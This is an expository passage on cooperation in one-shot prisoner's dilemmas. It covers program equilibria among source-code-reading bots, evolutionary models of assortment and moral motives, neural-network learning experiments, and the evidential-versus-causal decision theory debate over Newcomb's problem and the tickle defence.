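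With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. Suppose Bob submits one and Ann considers a program that sometimes defects. Bob's program copies hers with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperates, so Ann faces the same calculation as a player with a similarity value of 1 − ε who considers leaving full cooperation. Full cooperation survived down to a similarity of 2/3, so Ann gains by defecting occasionally only if ε is above 1/3. Checking only whether she would gain by submitting DefectBot would put the limit too high, at 1/2, because DefectBot earns her 1 + 4ε and mutual cooperation earns her 3.

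The arithmetic is the same as for similar players, but here 1 − ε is the probability that Bob's program runs Ann's and copies the result, so Ann's choice of program causally affects what Bob's program does. A causal decision theorist would ignore a similarity value, because changing her own strategy doesn't cause the other player to follow. Bob also sets the probability himself, and Ann can read it in his code.

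*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game where a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, so Ann has less to gain by defecting and ε can be as high as 2/3.

The next table shows what each program earns against four opponents, with ε set to 1 percent. The search limits are high enough for every proof needed.

| Program | An exact copy | A reworded copy | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
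|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |

Cooperation would still be fragile if programs based on proofs and programs based on simulation defected against each other. Oesterheld shows that the proof-based FairBot and the simulation-based ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. FairBot can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, so it cooperates too.

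The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires proof of certain defection against DefectBot will defect against it. The two cooperate if PrudentBot instead requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least 1 − ε. Even programs that don't depend on the exact wording of each other's code can therefore fail to cooperate if one program's test is too strict.

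### More players and more outcomes

With three players, the ε-grounded FairBot may never halt, because each program has to simulate two others. Those two start four more simulations, and when ε is below 1/2, new simulations tend to start faster than old ones end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that the probability that the process ever stops is then at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine when ε is 10 percent.

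Their solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Each program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulation therefore starts closer to the first number below ε, where all of them stop. The simulations give each program an imaginary history of earlier rounds, so it can punish anyone who defected in them, as players do in a repeated game.

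Cooper and colleagues prove a "folk theorem" for these programs. Any expected payoffs that the players could achieve together are the outcome of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit her to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so every achievable pair of payoffs in which both exceed 1 is an equilibrium outcome.

The theorem fails if each program has its own private list of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The others can prevent this only if both hire lawyers, in which case everybody gets 9.

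Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. The other two simulate it with different random numbers, so each sees it defect at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, he gets about 10.66. Either way, he gets more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared random numbers.

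Running several independent simulations can sometimes make up for the lack of shared random numbers. In another of their examples, the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second, who then receives $6 and can keep it all or return $4. Suppose the second player's program is greedy with probability *q*. If the first player's program simulates it once and sends the money only if the result is fair, the second player expects (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars. When *q* is small, this is more than the $2 it would get by always returning $4. If the first player's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the expected amount falls to (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is less than $2 for any *q* above zero. It is still an open question which outcomes simulation can reach in general without shared random numbers.

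### Seeing only one noisy number

Players rarely have full access to each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and his co-authors ask how little the players need to see to cooperate. In their model, each player's program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are, with some random noise added.

In the main example, each program is defined by a single threshold, θ₁ for Ann's and θ₂ for Bob's. Each program observes |θ₁ − θ₂| plus its own noise, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its threshold. If Ann chooses 1/2 and Bob chooses 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. Ann's program cooperates when its noise is at most 1/4, which happens 25 percent of the time. Bob's cooperates when its noise is at most 1/2, which happens 50 percent of the time.

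The payoffs are *G* for mutual cooperation, *G* + 1 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Let *G* be 3. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose Ann lowers hers by a small amount δ. Her program now defects with probability 2δ, because the observed difference has risen by δ and her threshold has fallen by δ. Bob's program defects with probability δ. Ann gains 1 whenever she defects and loses 3 whenever Bob does, so her expected payoff changes by 2δ − 3δ, or −δ, and she does better by keeping her threshold at 1.

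A threshold above 1 would be too tolerant. If both players chose 1.5, Ann could lower hers to 1 and defect half the time. The total would be at most 1.5, so Bob's program would still cooperate every time.

Proposition 1 of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* covers noise that is uniform between 0 and any maximum ε, for any *G* of at least 2. A pair of thresholds is an equilibrium if and only if either both are zero or below, so the players always defect, or the two are equal and lie between 0 and ε. The players can therefore cooperate fully in equilibrium however large ε is, by both setting their thresholds to ε. But every lower shared threshold is also an equilibrium, so they could instead settle on cooperating half the time, or hardly ever.

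Full cooperation isn't stable in this example if a lone defector gets 5. Starting from thresholds of 1, Ann gains δ − 2δ² by lowering hers by δ, so she would lower it to 0.75. A shared threshold is still stable up to 2/3, where each player cooperates two-thirds of the time. Players with a similarity value of 1/2 cooperate at the same rate, because lowering a threshold raises the other player's chance of defecting by half as much as one's own.

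The shape of the noise can also matter. When *G* = 2, the gain and loss from a small deviation cancel if the noise is uniform. If the noise instead follows a bell curve, the shared threshold can't be higher than the value where the curve peaks, so the players cooperate at most half the time.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also contains a folk theorem. For any pair of strategies that gives each player at least what she can guarantee herself, some measure of difference makes that pair an equilibrium. The proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both players submit the chosen programs and 1 otherwise. This is the same test CliqueBot uses, and it is just as fragile. The theorem therefore shows that a single number can be enough to sustain any such pair, but not that a natural measure of similarity would be.

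With a more natural measure of similarity, one that always rates copies at least as similar as non-copies and meets some further conditions, the best equilibrium for the players is unique and gives them equal payoffs. This result applies to symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The game in which a lone defector gets 4 meets this requirement, but the one in which a lone defector gets 5 doesn't, because defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

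### Making mutual defection the unstable outcome

Inspection adds cooperative equilibria without removing those of the original game. If Bob submits DefectBot, Ann can't do better than submit it too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the general rule that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when each player submits a program that ignores its input and plays her equilibrium strategy.

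Lopsided outcomes also become equilibria. Ann and Bob could submit programs that check each other's text and, if it is as expected, Ann's always cooperates while Bob's cooperates 60 percent of the time. Ann then gets 1.8 on average and Bob gets 3.8. If either player switches programs, the other player's program defects, so Ann would get at most 1 by switching. Bob's program could even cooperate only a third of the time, giving Ann 1 and Bob about 4.33.

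*Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) proposed a way to discard mutual defection. It reverses brilee's picture by making universal defection the equilibrium that a slight disturbance upsets. DefectBot is a best reply to DefectBot, but so are CliqueBot and many other programs. Those programs do as well against DefectBot and better against some other opponents, so a player who thinks Bob might not submit DefectBot has a reason to prefer them.

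Kosoy makes this precise with an idea from physics. In a thermodynamic equilibrium, each player chooses every strategy with a probability proportional to

exp(*u*/*T*)

where *u* is the strategy's expected payoff and *T* is a "temperature". At a high temperature, the players choose almost at random. At a low one, they nearly always choose the best strategy, and the more a mistake would cost them, the rarer it is. Kosoy then lets the temperature fall towards zero and keeps only the equilibria that appear in the limit.

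A small example shows how this works against defection. Suppose the only programs available are DefectBot and one version of CliqueBot, and each player submits CliqueBot with probability *p*. CliqueBot is worth 1 + 2*p* and DefectBot is worth 1. Since CliqueBot is never worth less, each player submits it at least half the time at any temperature, which makes it worth at least 1 more than DefectBot. This advantage has more effect as the temperature falls. The players submit CliqueBot about 84 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 98 percent at 0.5, and always in the limit as the temperature approaches zero. Mutual defection is therefore not the limit of any thermodynamic equilibrium, even though it is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

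Kosoy believes that the same is true when players can submit any program up to a given length, but offers no proof. Even if it is true, it would not be enough to secure full cooperation. One variant of CliqueBot cooperates with its copies only with probability *p* and defects against everything else. According to Kosoy, a pair of these passes the temperature test for any *p* above zero. If *p* is 1/2, the players get 2.25 each, and if *p* is 1 percent, they get 1.03 each, barely more than if both always defected.

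Kosoy interprets such a program as an endless series of threats. The first threat is to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability *p*. The second is to defect against anyone who doesn't make the first threat, and so on. If the series ended, nobody would have a reason to make the last threat, and without it nobody would have a reason to make the one before, and so on back to the first. Kosoy's second proposal, the metathreat hierarchy, therefore allows only a fixed number of levels.

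At the first level, the players submit rules for responding to each other's moves. Every rule must sometimes make at least one particular move regardless of what the other player does, much as an ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates regardless of its opponent. The two rules then respond to each other repeatedly, and the players receive the long-run average payoff. Kosoy applies the temperature test to the choice of rules.

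Kosoy conjectures that the only rules that survive in the prisoner's dilemma are those under which a player always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers defection with cooperation only with a tiny probability. Two players with such rules end up cooperating, which would make mutual cooperation the only equilibrium at the first level. In a comment, Kosoy adds that this fails if mutual cooperation is worth less than the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that average is 2.5, and mutual cooperation is worth more, at 3.

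Kosoy describes the post as an informal summary of ideas that need more work. It leaves open whether the set of equilibria keeps changing as levels are added, and whether all the equilibria are efficient. If the conjecture about the first level is right, the theory, unlike Löb's theorem or any of the folk theorems, would require cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the players have to reveal

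All of these results depend on each player having reliable information about the other. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." They consider the perfect exchange of source code artificial and think people's ability to read one another barely resembles it.

Oesterheld is somewhat more hopeful about organisations. In Filan's interview, he suggests that a charity could publish the program it uses to decide how to spend its money, and that governments' laws and constitutions already show part of how they make decisions. But many players have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a firm that trades shares by computer doesn't want its competitors to know how its program works.

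The information must also be about whatever makes the final choice. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms. Each finds its proof before the other prints an answer, so what one prints can't affect the other. Critch argues that it is still logically impossible for one to print "defect" at that point and collect 5, because the other couldn't have proved that such a program would cooperate.

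That reply works only if the code alone determines the player's move. If Ann shows Bob's program FairBot's code but can still overrule FairBot's answer, Bob's program cooperates based on a proof about FairBot, even though Ann makes the final choice. Ann then faces an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with an opponent that is sure to cooperate, and by the causal argument she should defect.

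## Testing cooperation under selection and learning

In the models so far, players cooperate because they reason about one another or submit programs that do. brilee's equation instead describes a quantity that changes over time. To derive such an equation from the prisoner's dilemma, we need a population in which strategies that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or other people copy them. The standard model is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's.

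### Random pairing

Let *x* be the share of people who always defect, and let everyone else always cooperate. If pairs form at random, cooperators get 3 from other cooperators and nothing from defectors, for an average of 3(1 − *x*). Defectors get 5 from cooperators and 1 from each other, for an average of 5 − 4*x*. Defectors therefore earn 2 − *x* more than cooperators, and (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*) more than the population average, so

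dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − x)

This is brilee's logistic equation multiplied by an extra factor, 2 − *x*, which is between 1 and 2 and so speeds up the collapse. If 1 percent of people defect at the start, defectors pass 50 percent after about 2.5 units of time and 99 percent after about 6.6, compared with 4.6 and 9.2 without the extra factor. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, the factor would be 1 and brilee's equation would hold as written.

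One can derive the analogy from the game, but only by leaving out the correlation between players' choices that Hofstadter's argument depends on. With random pairing, a cooperator is no more likely than a defector to meet a cooperator.

### Pairing like with like

Now suppose that each person meets someone of their own type with probability *r*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Biologists call *r* the assortment. A cooperator now meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *x*), and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *x*). Working out the average payoffs as before gives

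dx/dt = x(1 − x)[2 − 4r − (1 − r)x]

When defectors are rare, *x* is close to zero and the bracket is close to 2 − 4*r*, so defectors die out if *r* is above 1/2. When nearly everyone defects, the bracket is close to 1 − 3*r*, so a few cooperators can spread if *r* is above 1/3. If *r* is between 1/3 and 1/2, each type spreads when it is rare, and the population settles where the bracket is zero. Cooperators then make up (3*r* − 1)/(1 − *r*) of the population.

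| Assortment *r* | Growth rate of rare defectors | Share of cooperators in the long run | Average payoff in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 8% | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 33% | 1.80 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 64% | 2.40 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 100% | 3.00 |

With perfect assortment, the equation becomes dx/dt = −2x(1 − x), which is brilee's equation with the sign reversed and the rate doubled. Lowering *r* from 1 to 0.99 changes the growth rate of rare defectors only from −2 to −1.96. Even at *r* = 0.6, their share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent in about 5.8 units of time. Universal cooperation, which brilee thought unstable, becomes stable once *r* exceeds 1/2.

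The thresholds 1/2 and 1/3 also appeared for a single player whose opponent is either tied to her or chooses independently. A rare defector's randomly chosen partners nearly all cooperate, like an independent opponent who always cooperates, while a rare cooperator's randomly chosen partners nearly all defect.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms explained this agreement in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). A strategy's fitness is its average payoff against the partners its users meet. When pairing is correlated, biologists calculate this average by weighting each payoff by the probability of meeting that partner given the user's strategy. Evidential decision theorists calculate the expected value of an act in the same way. Selection can therefore favour cooperating even though defecting strictly dominates it.

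Causal decision theorists can accept all of this. Cooperators do better as a type because they more often have cooperative partners, and that depends on how the population forms pairs. Skyrms's result shows that conditional expected utility correctly measures how fast a strategy spreads, but not whether an individual should maximise it.

### When cooperation can last but not begin

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation needs less assortment to get started than to take over completely. Other payoffs can reverse this. If defecting against a cooperator earns 3.5 instead of 5, a population of cooperators can keep defectors out once *r* is above 0.2, but a few cooperators can spread among defectors only if *r* is above 1/3. Between those values, the outcome depends on how many people already cooperate. At *r* = 0.25, cooperation spreads only if more than two-thirds do, and otherwise dies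 out.

A proof that cooperation is stable therefore does not show that a population of defectors could reach it. In this example, with the same payoffs and assortment, the population would stay where it started whether everyone cooperated or everyone defected.

### Selection for moral motives

The people in this model always cooperate or always defect, which makes cooperation look somewhat safer than it is. At *r* = 0.6, cooperators keep out people who always defect, but someone who defected one time in six would earn slightly more than the cooperators. The arithmetic is the same as for players with a similarity value of 0.6. If people who defect only some of the time can appear, full cooperation needs an *r* of at least 2/3.

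Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let selection act on people's motives instead of their acts. Each person has a utility function, which other people cannot see, and chooses the strategy that maximises it. The payoffs of the game then determine whose motives spread. Alger and Weibull find that selection favours a type they call *homo moralis*, whose utility from playing *x* against someone who plays *y* is

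(1 − *κ*)π(*x*, *y*) + *κ*π(*x*, *x*)

Here *x* and *y* are strategies, and π is the payoff to the player whose strategy comes first. The first term is the player's own payoff. The second is what she would get if the other player also used her strategy, which is Alger and Weibull's version of Kant's rule to act only as you could will everyone to act. The degree of morality, *κ*, is the weight she gives the second term. At 0 she is selfish, as in standard economic models, and at 1 she does whatever would be best if everyone did it.

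Their main theorem is that the stable degree of morality *κ* equals the assortment *r*. A rare mutant who plays *y* in a population that plays *x* meets another mutant with probability *r* and a resident otherwise, so mutants earn (1 − *r*)π(*y*, *x*) + *r*π(*y*, *y*) on average. A resident with *κ* = *r* maximises this same expression when she chooses her own strategy. The residents therefore already play the strategy that would earn a mutant the most, so a mutant can at most match them.

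The theorem holds only if the residents have a unique best reply to their own strategy, and even then they are safe only against mutants who behave differently from them. Other motives are unstable if they lead to a single, different way of behaving and any strategy can arise by mutation.

Alger and Weibull apply the theorem to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. These are the payoffs used here with 2 added to each, which doesn't affect the results. The probability of cooperating rises with *κ* exactly as it did with the similarity value *b*, from 0 at 1/4 to 1 at 2/3. Full siblings, for whom *r* is 1/2, would cooperate two-thirds of the time. When assortment is below 1/4, selection does not eliminate selfishness, because slightly moral people defect as well. But in a game where people choose how much to contribute to a public good, even a little morality raises contributions,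 so any positive assortment selects against selfish people.

The results for *κ* and *b* match because, for two players, this utility function is the same formula that Kundu and colleagues use for a player who considers changing strategy. But their similarity value represents a belief that the other player will follow, whereas *homo moralis* can be sure that nobody will follow and still give weight to what would happen if they did. Evolution could therefore produce people who behave like evidential decision theorists without believing that their choices are evidence of anything. Alger and Weibull also give a reason for *b* to have a particular value, which Kundu and colleagues do not.

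### Kantians among ordinary maximisers

The economist John Roemer has a different account of moral reasoning. His Kantian optimisers care only about their own payoffs, but they ask whether they would gain if everybody scaled their acts up or down by the same factor, whereas ordinary maximisers consider changing only their own act. In the prisoner's dilemma, the act is the probability of cooperating, and two Kantians cooperate with certainty when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

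Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, ask whether Kantians could survive among maximisers when pairs form at random. They find that the answer depends on whether players can recognise each other's type. If they can, Kantians cooperate with each other and defect against maximisers. A Kantian then gets a payoff of 3 against another Kantian and 1 against a maximiser, while a maximiser always gets 1, so Kantians take over.

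If people can't recognise each other's types, a Kantian has to use the same probability of cooperating with every partner. She knows what share of the population are maximisers, who will defect, and expects other Kantians to do whatever she does. With the payoffs used here, she always cooperates if at least half the population is Kantian, and cooperates less often as that share falls. At a quarter or below, she always defects.

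Maximisers earn more than Kantians whenever Kantians cooperate at all, and Curry and Roemer conclude that maximisers drive Kantians out unless the two behave identically. In this example, the Kantians' share would shrink towards a quarter and stop there, because by then they too are defecting, so cooperation dies out although some Kantians survive. This is consistent with Alger and Weibull's theorem, since hidden types and random pairing mean zero assortment, which favours selfish behaviour.

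Recognising maximisers protects a Kantian only if she responds to them correctly. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows how she can go wrong in a public-good game. For example, suppose that each unit contributed is worth 1 to each player, and that contributing *x* units costs the contributor *x*²/2. A maximiser contributes 1 unit, and two Kantians playing each other contribute 2 each. If a Kantian facing a maximiser imagines scaling both their contributions, she contributes about 1.62.

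| | Partner is a Kantian | Partner is a maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Kantian who scales whole contributions** | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| **Maximiser facing such Kantians** | 2.12 | 1.50 |

These payoffs form a new prisoner's dilemma, in which being a maximiser is the dominant choice. To fix this, Sloev and Lianos have the Kantian scale only the part of each contribution above what a maximiser would give. The maximiser's excess is zero, and scaling zero still gives zero, so the Kantian can't imagine the maximiser giving more. She then contributes 1 unit and both get 1.50. Kantians now do at least as well as maximisers against every partner, and better against each other. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma itself, because a maximiser's probability of cooperating is already zero.

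The outcome of selection can also depend on where the population starts. Roemer claimed that Kantians drive maximisers to extinction in games of pure coordination, where the players' interests coincide. *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?* (Laslier, 2020) used an explicit model of evolution to show that this does not always happen. In Hi-Lo, for instance, maximisers who have already settled on the better option get 2 each, the same as Kantians, so Kantians have no advantage over them.

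### What keeps cooperators together

Assortment can disappear as defectors exploit it. Suppose cooperators adopt a signal, cooperate with anyone who gives it, and defect against everyone else. A few of them can invade a population of defectors, because they get 3 from each other and 1 from the rest. But a defector who learns the signal gets 5 from every cooperator. Curry and Roemer, drawing on the economist Arthur Robson's work on such a "secret handshake", conclude that it sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only in the short run, because sooner or later a mutant will give the signal and then defect.

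The signal works for longer if it is hard to fake, as a program's code is when that code determines the final choice. If cooperators detect an impostor with probability *d* and defect against her, she earns 5 − 4*d* on average while impostors are rare. Cooperators who never mistake one another for impostors earn 3, so they do better than she does only if *d* is above 1/2. Alternatively, giving the signal could lower an impostor's payoff by more than 2 without lowering a cooperator's. Alger and Weibull avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can see another person's type or choose a partner.

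Living in separate groups also creates assortment, but it may not last. In Neal's example, one group has 90 percent cooperators and the other has 10 percent, which gives an assortment of 0.64. Suppose people pair only within their group, reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and have offspring who stay in the group.

| Generation | Share of cooperators in both groups together |
|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
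| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 47% |

Cooperators become more common at first because the cooperative group grows faster. But defectors always earn more within each group, and by the fourth generation more than a third of the initially cooperative group defects. The groups have become more alike, so a partner's group is a weaker predictor of their type. Cooperation would last only if something kept sorting people into new groups.

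Families are a reliable source of assortment. If each child copies one of two parents at random, two siblings copy the same parent half the time, whatever types are common in the wider population. New families form in every generation, so assortment between siblings stays at 1/2. Alger and Weibull note that the same reasoning applies to traits children learn from their parents. This reasoning doesn't explain cooperation between unrelated strangers, who would need another reliable source of assortment.

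### Learning from a random start

Learning can also happen without a population, when two people or programs adjust their strategies to each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) tested whether neural networks could find the cooperative equilibria of a game in which players see a noisy signal of how different they are from each other.

The game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating took skill. Each network received random inputs, and its outputs were compared with two target functions, one for full cooperation and one for full defection. The closer the outputs came to a target, the more the network counted as choosing that act. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5, while a lone defector got 0 and a lone cooperator −6. Adding 6 to each payoff gives 5, 1, 6 and 0. This is an easier dilemma than the usual one because defecting raises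 a player's own payoff by only 1 and lowers the other's by 5.

The two networks took turns adjusting their parameters, each raising its own payoff while the other stayed fixed. Starting from random parameters, they generally ended in mutual defection. Over 26 runs, the average payoff was −5.26, slightly worse than full mutual defection because the networks had not learned to defect perfectly.

In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately against a copy of itself and against a randomly generated network. All 28 pairs learned to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to move towards defecting as it grew. The networks then took turns learning against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 pairs reached an equilibrium with partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, 56 percent of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

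Random starts fail because a policy of cooperating only with similar networks helps a network only if the other network has such a policy too. Against a network that ignores similarity, defecting is the best reply. A network would have to find by chance both the difficult cooperative act and the right way to use the difference signal while its opponent did the same. When networks learn in turns, a new policy in effect meets no copies of itself. Training against a copy lets it do so, much as high assortment lets a rare cooperator meet other cooperators.

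The first stage of training left the networks cooperating almost fully, but they quickly unlearned part of this cooperation in the second. In the least cooperative of the 26 successful runs, one player got only −4.85. The cooperative equilibria attract learners that start close enough to one, but this learning method doesn't reliably preserve full cooperation.

### Later work on learning

More recent learners have learned to cooperate without training against copies, though in a repeated game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents with fixed, randomly chosen rules for responding to the previous round. The networks learned to cooperate with each other without being told which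 kind of opponent they faced.

When the fixed opponents were absent, or when the networks knew who their opponent was, they ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues trace the success to a chain of three effects:

1. Varied opponents reward a network for working out whom it faces and adapting during the game.
2. A network that adapts is open to extortion, meaning that its opponent can steer it into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the payoffs.
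3. When two extortionate networks meet, each steers the other towards cooperating, and further training strengthens this.

None of this works in a one-shot game, because the networks need earlier rounds to influence each other. The experiment shows that ordinary learning can escape mutual defection if the training opponents are varied enough, but similarity was not the reason the networks cooperated.

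*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of learners that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such a learner treats itself as part of the world it predicts, so its own choice can be evidence about what similar learners will do. In a one-shot dilemma with an identical copy, it can cooperate because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

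This theory explains where a belief in correlation might come from. Meulemans and colleagues consider learners that give a higher prior probability to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of one agent's description also applies to the other, so these learners expect some similarity before they observe any other agent. Agents can actually be similar because they share an origin, like two copies of one AI model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. Kundu and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which language-model agents infer their similarity from records of past play.

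Meulemans and colleagues prove that these learners come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium if the possibilities they consider include the true state of the world. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. Experience corrects an agent's predictions about what actually happens, but an agent that always defects never observes what its twin would have done had it cooperated.

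## Checking that the correlation survives reflection

Finney recalls that one of the most common responses among Hofstadter's friends was to agree with every step of his argument, conclude that the other player would cooperate, and then decide to defect and "really do well". The calculations so far can't represent this change of mind because they start from a match probability *p* or a similarity value *b* that stays fixed while the player thinks. But if a player learns enough about herself by thinking about the game, her act may no longer give her any evidence about the other player, however alike they are.

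Philosophers worked out this objection for Newcomb's problem, so it applies here only if the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure.

### From a predictor to a fellow prisoner

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has filled or not filled the closed box before you choose:

| | It predicted one box | It predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

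Lewis turns this into a prisoner's dilemma by changing one inessential detail at a time:

1. The prediction doesn't have to come first. All that matters is that your choice can't affect it, so the predictor could make it while you choose, or afterwards.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process that could have supported one.
3. That process could be a replica of you facing the same choice. You get the million if and only if the replica leaves his thousand.
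4. The replica can be imperfect, and the most readily available one is another person in your position. You get your million if and only if she leaves her thousand, and she gets hers if and only if you leave yours.

The usual payoffs fit this pattern if the amount in the second box can vary slightly. The closed box holds 3 if the other player cooperates and nothing if she defects, while the second box adds 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. Taking both boxes still gives a higher payoff whatever she does.

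According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, have argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ significantly. One worry is that a player who is sure of being matched sees only two possible outcomes, and so is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. This worry has little force when the match is imperfect. At a match probability of 75 percent, all four outcomes are possible, yet an evidential decision theorist still cooperates and a causal one still defects. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) also defends Lewis against Bermúdez.

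### What introspection can reveal

Evidential decision theorists had their own reason to want correlations to disappear on reflection. Oesterheld discusses an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory, in which a gene makes people both likely to chew gum and likely to die of throat abscesses. The gum itself protects them:

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Chew gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
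| **Don't chew gum** | 99% die | 11% die |

Most chewers have the gene, so chewing is a bad sign. A naive evidential decision theorist would therefore give up gum, although gum would lower her risk whether or not she had the gene.

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a thoughtful one would keep chewing. If the gene works by making her want gum, she can notice that she wants it. That is the bad news, and actually chewing adds nothing to it. In symbols,

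P(gene | wants gum and chews) = P(gene | wants gum)

Her desire "screens off" the act from the gene. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the idea of a sensation that reveals the hidden cause. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a tickle in the little finger whenever the million is in the closed box. Real players feel no such tickle, so Eells relied on their knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, which became known as a "metatickle". He argued that whatever makes a rational player predictable must work through her beliefs and desires, because they produce her choice.

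The defence justifies chewing gum but threatens superrational cooperation. In Neal's example of two groups, a player had reason to cooperate only while she didn't know which group she was in. Eells's argument implies that she can find out by noticing her own inclination, and so learn what to expect of her partner. Her own act then gives her no further evidence about her partner, so she should defect.

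The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews objections to the defence. Paul Horwich objects that a player may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they lead to her choice. Lewis and John Pollock point out that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that decision theory should apply to them too. These objections do little to help Hofstadter's case, because they preserve the correlation for players who understand themselves poorly, while his players are supposed to be ideal reasoners.

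### Following the deliberation step by step

Eells assumed that the player knows her own mind by the end of deliberation, but didn't at first explain how. Huttegger describes Brian Skyrms's model of the process, in which the player starts out undecided and becomes steadily more inclined towards whichever act currently has the higher expected value. Her act is evidence about the other player while she is undecided, but this evidence weakens as she approaches certainty either way.

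To apply the model to the prisoner's dilemma, let *x* be the probability that she will end up cooperating, and suppose she thinks the other player is just as likely to cooperate. Let *g* be the strength of the tie, which is how much more probable the other player's cooperation is if she cooperates than if she defects. As before, cooperating is better when *g* is above (1 + *x*)/(3 + *x*), which rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. Suppose, for example, that *g* = 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 1 when she is equally likely to choose either act and 0 when she is certain which she will choose. If she starts with more than about a 10 percent chance of cooperating, she deliberates until that chance reaches 86 percent, then stops because the two acts are worth the same. If she starts lower, she ends up certain to defect.

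Skyrms found the same kind of sticking point in Newcomb's problem. His player is almost sure that taking one box is right but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Huttegger thinks that this player stops reflecting too soon. Both acts look equally good to her, but her act is still evidence about what is in the closed box, so she still has something to learn about herself. In his own model, her act becomes weaker evidence the longer she reflects, whether or not she is close to a decision. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but she eventually takes both, wherever she started.

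The same would happen in the prisoner's dilemma. If the correlation starts at 1 and loses 10 percent of its current value with each round of thought, it falls to 0.48 after seven rounds, too weak to sustain cooperation even in a player who was almost certain to cooperate. After eleven rounds it is 0.31, too weak to sustain cooperation in any player.

This shows how brilee's worry could apply to a one-shot game. There is no time for defection to spread through a population, but a player can still come to favor defection as she thinks. If she stopped after six rounds, with the tie at 0.53, she could still cooperate. Huttegger sets aside the time and effort that thinking takes because he wants to compare the best versions of the two decision theories.

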